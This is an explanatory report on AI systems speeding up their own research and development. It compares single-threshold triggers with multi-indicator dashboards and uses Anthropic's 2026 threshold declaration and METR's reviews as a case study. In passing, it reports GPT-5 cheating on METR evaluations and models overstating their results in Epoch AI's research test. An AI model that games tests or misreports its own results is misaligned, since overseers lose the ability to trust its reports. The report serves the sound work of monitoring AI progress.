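# Single thresholds and multi-indicator dashboards as warning triggers for AI that speeds up its own development

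## What is AI self-acceleration, and what is a trigger for?

AI self-acceleration means that AI progress speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research and development. If this happened fast enough, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone had prepared for them. Companies and governments have therefore looked for a trigger, which is a condition set in advance that leads to a stated response once it is met, such as a report, an inspection or a halt to development. The condition might use one measurement or several, and which works better depends a good deal on what is speeding up and how soon anyone could detect it.

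### Who does AI research at the end of 2026

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "AI R&D" to mean the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (mostly by writing code and assembling data), running them on large numbers of chips, and analysing the results.

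AI systems now take part in all of this, though very unevenly, and their role has grown furthest in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

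Results at OpenAI are more mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

People are still better than AI at judging what research is worth doing. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and its best model proposed a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of them. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models improved on the choice only about 20% of the time. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an experiment where agents tackled the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents handled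 the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people there also set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### The feedback loop

AI models improve when developers use more computing power ("compute") or find better software, which here means nearly everything apart from the chips, including training methods, model designs and data. People worry about a loop in which a better model finds better software, which yields an even better model on the same chips, which then finds further software improvements.

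This loop speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and otherwise it peters out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of hardware. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (6, then 18), the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and infinitely many would fit within eight months. No real system would do that, but the same dividing line applies in more serious models.

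*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition more generally. It depends on the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency rises as the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls. Higher efficiency has a direct effect on the flow, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. It also has an effect through AI, which is the percentage by which capabilities rise multiplied by the percentage by which 1% more capability increases the flow. If the two effects add up to more than 1, growth speeds up even with a fixed number of human researchers and chips, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. With hypothetical numbers, a direct effect of 0.4 and AI links of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so growth slows.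 If the last link were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the total would be 1.04 and growth would speed up.

By the paper's rough calibration, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of model ability, raises R&D productivity by at least 15%. The estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9% and rising. So AI can speed up AI research, perhaps by a lot, without the speedup sustaining itself. An "intelligence explosion" is more extreme still. In economists' models, the term strictly means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, but it is also used loosely for a period of extremely fast and accelerating progress.

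### Why it might not run away

The oldest doubt about self-acceleration is that ideas get harder to find, which the toy model already takes into account. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect of past discoveries is well below 1, and steady progress has required ever more research effort. For AI to speed up its own development, its contribution to research would have to make up the difference.

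A shortage of compute could also limit self-acceleration. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace compute, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. It still revises its estimate in response to the objection. Its best guess had been that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields one to four doublings of software; with hardware held constant, it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2. The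 line between a fizzle and an explosion is at 1, so the estimate no longer settles which would happen.

Experiments and training runs also take time, and the largest models take months to train. Forethought argues that developers could use part of any efficiency gain to train faster. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could allow a run three times shorter and a model ten times larger. Training time would then delay an explosion more than prevent it. Human bottlenecks may be harder to remove. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. This is already happening at Anthropic, where people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* also describes a dispute over data. The Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan argues that the need for real-world information will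 limit how fast AI can improve, while Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks AI companies can generate most of what AI research needs in-house.

These doubts are reasonable, but none is decisive. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, two of the economists behind the calibration review the possible bottlenecks and don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The experts whom CSET brought together in July 2025 also disagreed. CSET concluded that new data may not settle the disagreement, because people start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and that it may be hard to detect an explosion in advance or to rule one out.

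### What a trigger does

If the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development may stay ambiguous until late, someone has to decide how to act on it while it is still unclear. Setting a trigger means making that decision in advance.

One reason to do so is speed. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software first doubles in a month and each later doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next four take 19 days, 12 days, under 8 days and under 5 days. Taken literally, the entire series fits inside one quarterly reporting period. This is an extreme case that assumes stronger returns to research than Forethought expects on fixed hardware. But a regulator who waited for two or three quarters of confirming data would risk acting too late even under much milder assumptions.

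The other reason to commit in advance is that a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its lead, which gives the people deciding a motive to delay. Anthropic expects companies and governments to make such choices under competitive and geopolitical pressure, and they can always argue for one more month of data. A prior commitment doesn't remove that temptation, but it makes giving in to it visible. The drawback is that whoever writes the condition knows less than the people who must later follow it, and a badly chosen condition may be met at the wrong time or never.

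A trigger needs more than a number. Anthropic notes that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and the same applies to smaller responses.

How low to set a trigger depends on the response it sets off. Some triggers only start an inquiry, in which the company must file a report or let inspectors in. Others restrict development, for example by barring a larger training run. A needless inspection takes some staff time and causes some annoyance, while a needless halt could cost a company billions and hand the lead to a less careful competitor. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds, with inquiry triggers set low and restriction triggers set high. Forethought's proposal is roughly like this. Companies would commit not to push software progress beyond some multiple of its recent pace, for instance 5x, without strong safeguards in place, and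 would watch for signs that they had entered a buffer zone below that level.

### One number or several

A bright line is a trigger that takes effect when one measured quantity crosses one stated value. For example, a law could take the rate of AI progress in 2024 as its baseline and require a company to stop training larger models once its own rate, measured over twelve months, passes twice that baseline. A company at 1.9 times the baseline would not have to do anything.

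A dashboard shows several indicators side by side. For example, a regulator might check four readings every quarter: the company's rate of progress, its models' scores on research tasks, the speedup its staff report, and the share of its compute that AI agents use for research. Each reading has its own warning level. The regulator orders an inspection if two readings are above their levels, and a halt if three are. If the rate of progress is 1.9 and the other three readings are above their levels, the regulator orders a halt, although the bright line would not have triggered one. If the rate is 2.1 and the other readings are below their levels, the bright line would trigger a halt, but the dashboard would not trigger even an inspection.

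Chan and colleagues argue for using several metrics because no single one tracks the automation of AI research perfectly, and the strengths of one can offset the weaknesses of another. Two metrics together may also be more informative than either alone. For example, if a company hands more high-stakes decisions to AI while defects in AI-generated work are rising, that is more alarming than either trend by itself.

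The two designs are the ends of a range. Designs close to the bright line use a fixed aggregation rule to turn several numbers into one decision. The rule can be a count, as in the invented example, or a formula that produces a single composite indicator. Guided discretion is further along the range. Officials start from a formula's result and may depart from it if they give reasons. At the far end, officials look at the numbers and use their judgement. A dashboard with a strict rule resembles a bright line, since both give a definite answer that leaves officials no discretion. The bright line is also less simple than it looks, because a "rate of progress" usually comes from an index that pools many separate tests.

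### Misses, false alarms and late signals

A trigger can fail by not firing in a dangerous period or by firing in a safe one. Its hit rate is the share of dangerous periods in which it fires, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe periods in which it fires. If four out of forty quarters are dangerous, a trigger that fires in three of those four has a hit rate of 75%. If it also fires in nine of the thirty-six safe quarters, its false alarm rate is 25%, but nine of its twelve alarms are false. When danger is rare, even a modest false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually makes the trigger miss more dangerous periods.

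Indicators can be leading, changing before the event they track, or lagging, changing only after it. Chan and colleagues class tests of AI systems on research tasks as leading indicators, because a model must be able to do the work before it can take the work over. Even a capable model may not take over the work if the tools fit badly into how a company operates, so early signals tend to produce false alarms. A measured rise in the rate of progress is firmer evidence, but it comes later and may come too late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the self-improvement loop with a "reproduction number", like that of an epidemic, and finds that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. In the same model, progress can also be rapid without any self-amplification.

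### Uplift and the rate of progress

Much confusion about AI self-acceleration comes from mixing up two multiples, either of which could be meant by "twice as fast". Uplift is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. The rate of progress is how fast the overall capability of AI models rises, compared with a stated earlier period.

Even "uplift" needs a precise definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict reading, in which a 4x uplift means the company would be as happy with its AI as with no AI and staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was about 4x. Redwood Research doubts that the true figure is anywhere near that on the strict reading, and Anthropic also expects it was somewhat lower.

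Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work (the "uplift") to double the overall rate of progress, which is Anthropic's own threshold. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the uplift has to be the square of the software speedup, or about 4x to 9x. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the necessary uplift might be 10x. These are rough figures from a very simple model, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that doubling overall progress takes an uplift well above 2x. By the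 same arithmetic, a 2x uplift would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth to a quarter. A legal trigger set at "twice as fast" could therefore fire years early or very late if the law didn't specify whether that meant researchers' work, software or overall progress.

The rate of progress has the opposite weakness because it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A trigger based only on the rate of progress would fire on that acceleration whether people or AI had done the research.

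Accuracy, in both error rates and timing, is one test of a trigger design. Another is resistance to gaming, because the companies that a trigger would restrict also produce most of the readings. A third is legal clarity, which means that a company can tell beforehand what the rule requires and a court can tell afterwards whether the company broke it. The fourth is political force, the likelihood that people in power act when the trigger fires. How much each test counts depends on what the trigger sets off. A needless inspection does little harm, so a fair number of false alarms is acceptable. A trigger for a halt will probably face a legal challenge the first time anyone uses it, so legal clarity matters more.

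## What happened when a company set a single threshold for AI-driven acceleration?

Several AI companies have written a threshold for AI self-acceleration into their safety policies, but at quite different levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels. A model reached the lower one if its help, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, was equivalent to giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The upper level was fully automated AI research. One sign would be a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of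 its threshold, and mainly called for tighter security around the model. On those wordings, a company whose rate of progress had doubled would reach Google DeepMind's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's upper one.

Anthropic also chose a doubling as the threshold. In November 2026 it declared its threshold met, and it is so far the only company to have done so.

### How the wording changed

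Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in October 2024, and split it into two levels in March 2025. AI would reach the lower level when it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level when it dramatically accelerated "effective scaling", roughly the combined growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency. In February 2026, the company announced on its policy page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

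Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one threshold for automated research, which a model would reach if it could achieve in one year what took two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024. The threshold has a number and a baseline period, but readers pointed out that it could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, settled on the rate of progress. Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. But for anyone who had read the threshold as referring to productivity, the required uplift rose from 2x to perhaps 4x to 10x, by Cotra's calculation.

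The version that matters for the declaration is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. There are now two ways to meet the threshold. The models might be able to replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Or there might be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

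- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.
- The pace is double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also double the fastest extended pace it has seen without them. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
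- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

A footnote explains what doubling means. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold growth. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold. That is three normal years of software progress in one, at the top of Cotra's range.

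Version 3.4 also clarified how the threshold applies when AI offsets a slowdown. Suppose that without AI, progress would have fallen to half its old rate because ideas were running out, and research done by AI brought it back to the old rate. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, although a chart would show no change. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the trend might simply continue. That is defensible for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without meeting its own threshold. Anthropic admits in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

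### The company's assessments of itself

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In the first, published in February 2026, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and accepted the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's report drew on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

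METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that came in after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field of research. METR also urged Anthropic to report evidence that could give earlier warning. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company.

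By August the question was harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a second Risk Report in which the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research, though it still considered the most serious risks low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged its research was significantly faster because of AI, but did not believe it was yet twice as fast. The company was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had come from causes other than AI, but thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

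The private version of the same report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

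"Less than two" was literally true, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. Part of the problem is the threshold itself, because it makes whether a company is above or below it seem like the only thing worth reporting. A company at 1.2 and a company at 1.97 can both truthfully say they are below 2, although their situations are very different.

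In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by that date. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the threshold had not yet been reached in July. The two organisations still disagreed about what to tell the public, although they were looking at the same evidence.

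### METR measures the pace

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

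The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's comparison, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The result depended a good deal on the choice of models and methods. The following estimates come from METR's study, METR's reading of the August report and Anthropic's system cards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the estimates from the system cards.

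| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku | about 1.7 |
| Anthropic's index, with recent internal models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
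| METR's overall judgement | around 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An error in the earlier scores would distort the baseline and therefore the whole comparison.

The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when the Mythos model arrived and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes that reading hard to maintain. This is a serious problem for a regulator with only public data, because it can't test the models that provide this evidence.

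A rise in the pace does not show that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the rise. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this very uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. METR had only limited access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Much of its evidence also came from tasks with clear right answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

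### What the public could not see

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. That is a fair reason, but if details of how AI speeds up research would also speed up research elsewhere, companies will usually have the most reason to withhold the strongest evidence that the threshold has been met.

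METR negotiated the right to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, and to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. The redacted evidence influenced METR's judgement, and Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could print. That may be so, but METR also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

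On 6 November, four days before Anthropic made its own declaration, Cotra concluded from the public report and the policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version of the report.

### Three filings in sixteen days

Anthropic made its announcement in an unusual place, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that described the company to future investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The company filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Zinner compared the filing's passage about acceleration with the same passage in two later amendments.

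In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

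The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, is dated one day before the final amendment. In it, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace its research staff. The system card and the filing can both be right despite their apparent conflict, because the card assesses one existing model, while the filing relies on the company's overall pace and on future models. Version 3.4 allows this because it treats a doubling that Anthropic expects the same as one it observes.

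There is a good argument for letting expected acceleration count toward the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and a company that waited for them would make its safety decisions after the relevant work was done. If the threshold had not included the word "expect", it might have stayed unmet for months longer, with METR's estimate at 1.9, until another model came out.

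When a threshold counts expected acceleration, outsiders can't check whether it has been met. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR also could not disclose forecasts about future models. The declaration was inconvenient for Anthropic, which is some reason to believe it. But a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could use the same clause to do so by forecasting less acceleration.

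### How much judgement the line contains

Applying Anthropic's seemingly precise threshold in November 2026 meant answering several questions, and the evidence left most of them open.

The central estimate put the pace at 1.9 times its earlier rate, just short of doubling. But the interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and a rule has to specify how to treat an interval that includes 2. If the threshold counted as met only when the whole interval was above 2, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5, assuming the error stayed the same in proportion. If it counted as met as soon as the interval touched 2, an estimate of about 1.4 would be enough. Between those two figures, the data can't establish whether a company's pace has doubled. Version 3.4 requires only that the role of AI be "plausible" and doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be that the pace has doubled.

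This uncertainty range reflects only sampling error, and the choice of models and methods shifts the estimate by about the same amount. A company probably could not get a much more precise estimate within a few months, since each new model adds only one point to the trend.

The multiple also depends on the baseline. METR's ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Under version 3.4, the baseline should be the fastest extended pace without significant AI contributions, which might be from a different period. If coding agents were already helping in 2025, METR's baseline was somewhat too fast, and the true multiple is higher than 1.9. Nobody has shown how large this effect is.

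Version 3.4 also compares the pace of progress with what it would be *now* without significant help from AI, and METR's figures suggest a smaller speedup on this comparison. If the old pace was 1 and the present pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that, it contributes 0.72, and the pace without AI would be 1.18. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach nearly 2.7 times the old one before this comparison showed a doubling. This is rough arithmetic on a number that METR calls a guess, and there are other ways to divide up the credit, but it shows how a company at 1.9 could nearly meet the threshold on one comparison in the policy and fall well short on another. Cotra concludes that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by comparing its pace with the fastest sustained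 rate before AI contributed much.

The last condition is that continuing the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which supports Anthropic's conclusion, but METR's analysis of the bottlenecks is redacted.

Who makes the decision therefore matters more than the number. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on whether its assessment is adequate. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with some oversight powers, receive the decision afterwards. The threshold guides the officials' discretion more than it sets a strict cutoff, since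 a figure near 2 prompts a discussion whose outcome they decide.

The number was still useful. METR had a definite question to answer, Anthropic had to revise a public statement twice in sixteen days, and Cotra could reach a conclusion before the company did and show the reasoning. Probably none of this would have happened under a policy that merely promised caution if progress became worryingly fast.

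### What the declaration set off

Anthropic was much less definite about the consequences of meeting the threshold than about having met it. In the November filing, it said it was "evaluating the implications", was still assessing the data and would publish more. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The policy does list actions that Anthropic plans to take at this level. The company will run ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its staff and by AI systems. It will also test its models' alignment systematically, improve its internal attacks on its safeguards, and publish Risk Reports with outside review. These plans are substantial, but Anthropic had already made them for its own reasons, and a footnote describes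 the list as an overview of commitments found elsewhere. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, seven months before it declared the threshold met, so they would probably have happened without the threshold.

Anthropic also recommends more demanding standards for the whole industry. A company at this level should make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, including malicious insiders and groups backed by a leading state. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally. Before February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. This change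 loosened what the company would have to do on reaching the threshold, nine months before it did so.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither situation is easy to establish when several companies have similar capabilities and none is sure what the others are doing. Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, but the policy doesn't require it to.

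The definition of a "highly capable" model also has a gap. A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that *the model* crosses the threshold for automated research. This suits a model that can replace the research staff, but it fits badly with a doubling of progress, which describes a company over time rather than any particular model. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model, a day after writing that its newest model did not meet it. So it is unclear whether the duties that depend on a "highly capable" model had taken effect. One of these duties is a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. METR's work amounted to much of that review, but Anthropic had arranged it before the threshold was met.

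As a remedy, Anthropic suggests in version 3.4 that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, each with milder consequences. The July version did not include any such thresholds.

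## What signals could a dashboard show, and what does each one measure?

Anthropic has suggested adding thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure than a doubling of progress. The candidate signals fall into four groups: what AI models can do, how much they speed up the people who use them, how much money and computing power companies give them, and how fast new models improve on old ones. Capability test results usually change first and rates of progress last, and all of these signals can mislead in different ways.

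### What models can do

METR's "time horizon" is probably the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

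In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon is a leading indicator, but the figure is much less exact than it looks.

Time-horizon estimates are imprecise partly because the tests keep running out of hard tasks. In March 2026 METR's suite had about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026), and few of the tasks were very long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, that interval covers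 about thirteen months of progress. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times the size of the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A trigger set at a fixed horizon, say 40 hours, could therefore fire about four months early or late, while the same error would hardly affect a trigger based on the doubling time.

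Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the new, longer tasks also include a range where difficulty barely rises, horizons could increase sharply across that range without any change in the underlying pace of progress.

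Cheating also complicates evaluations. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs by hand, which is partly why one evaluation usually takes at least a week or two.

The most serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble research. METR designs them to be self-contained and scorable by computer, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data from inside AI companies and finds that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap may come from Naam's method, which estimates horizons from general capability scores instead of using METR's direct measurements, but only a very large error would close it. METR's November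 results also show a weakness in the models' judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

Tests of whole research tasks come closer to what a trigger is meant to detect. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores don't measure how much they would have invented without it. A test like this is expensive and loses most of its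 value once the answer is public.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Harder tests may give little notice. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of CSET's 2025 workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) sort research work into levels that rise from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. Scores at the upper levels may stay low until shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggest watching how quickly models progress through the lower levels. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy.

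### How much faster people work

The easiest way to measure uplift is to ask researchers. The median answer at Anthropic was about 4x in March 2026. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12x from the company's internal models. Chan and colleagues point out that people may overrate a new tool or underrate one they have grown used to. They may also leave out tasks that AI now does because they no longer think of those tasks as part of their job.

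The standard warning about such surveys comes from a 2025 METR trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer on the tasks where it was allowed.

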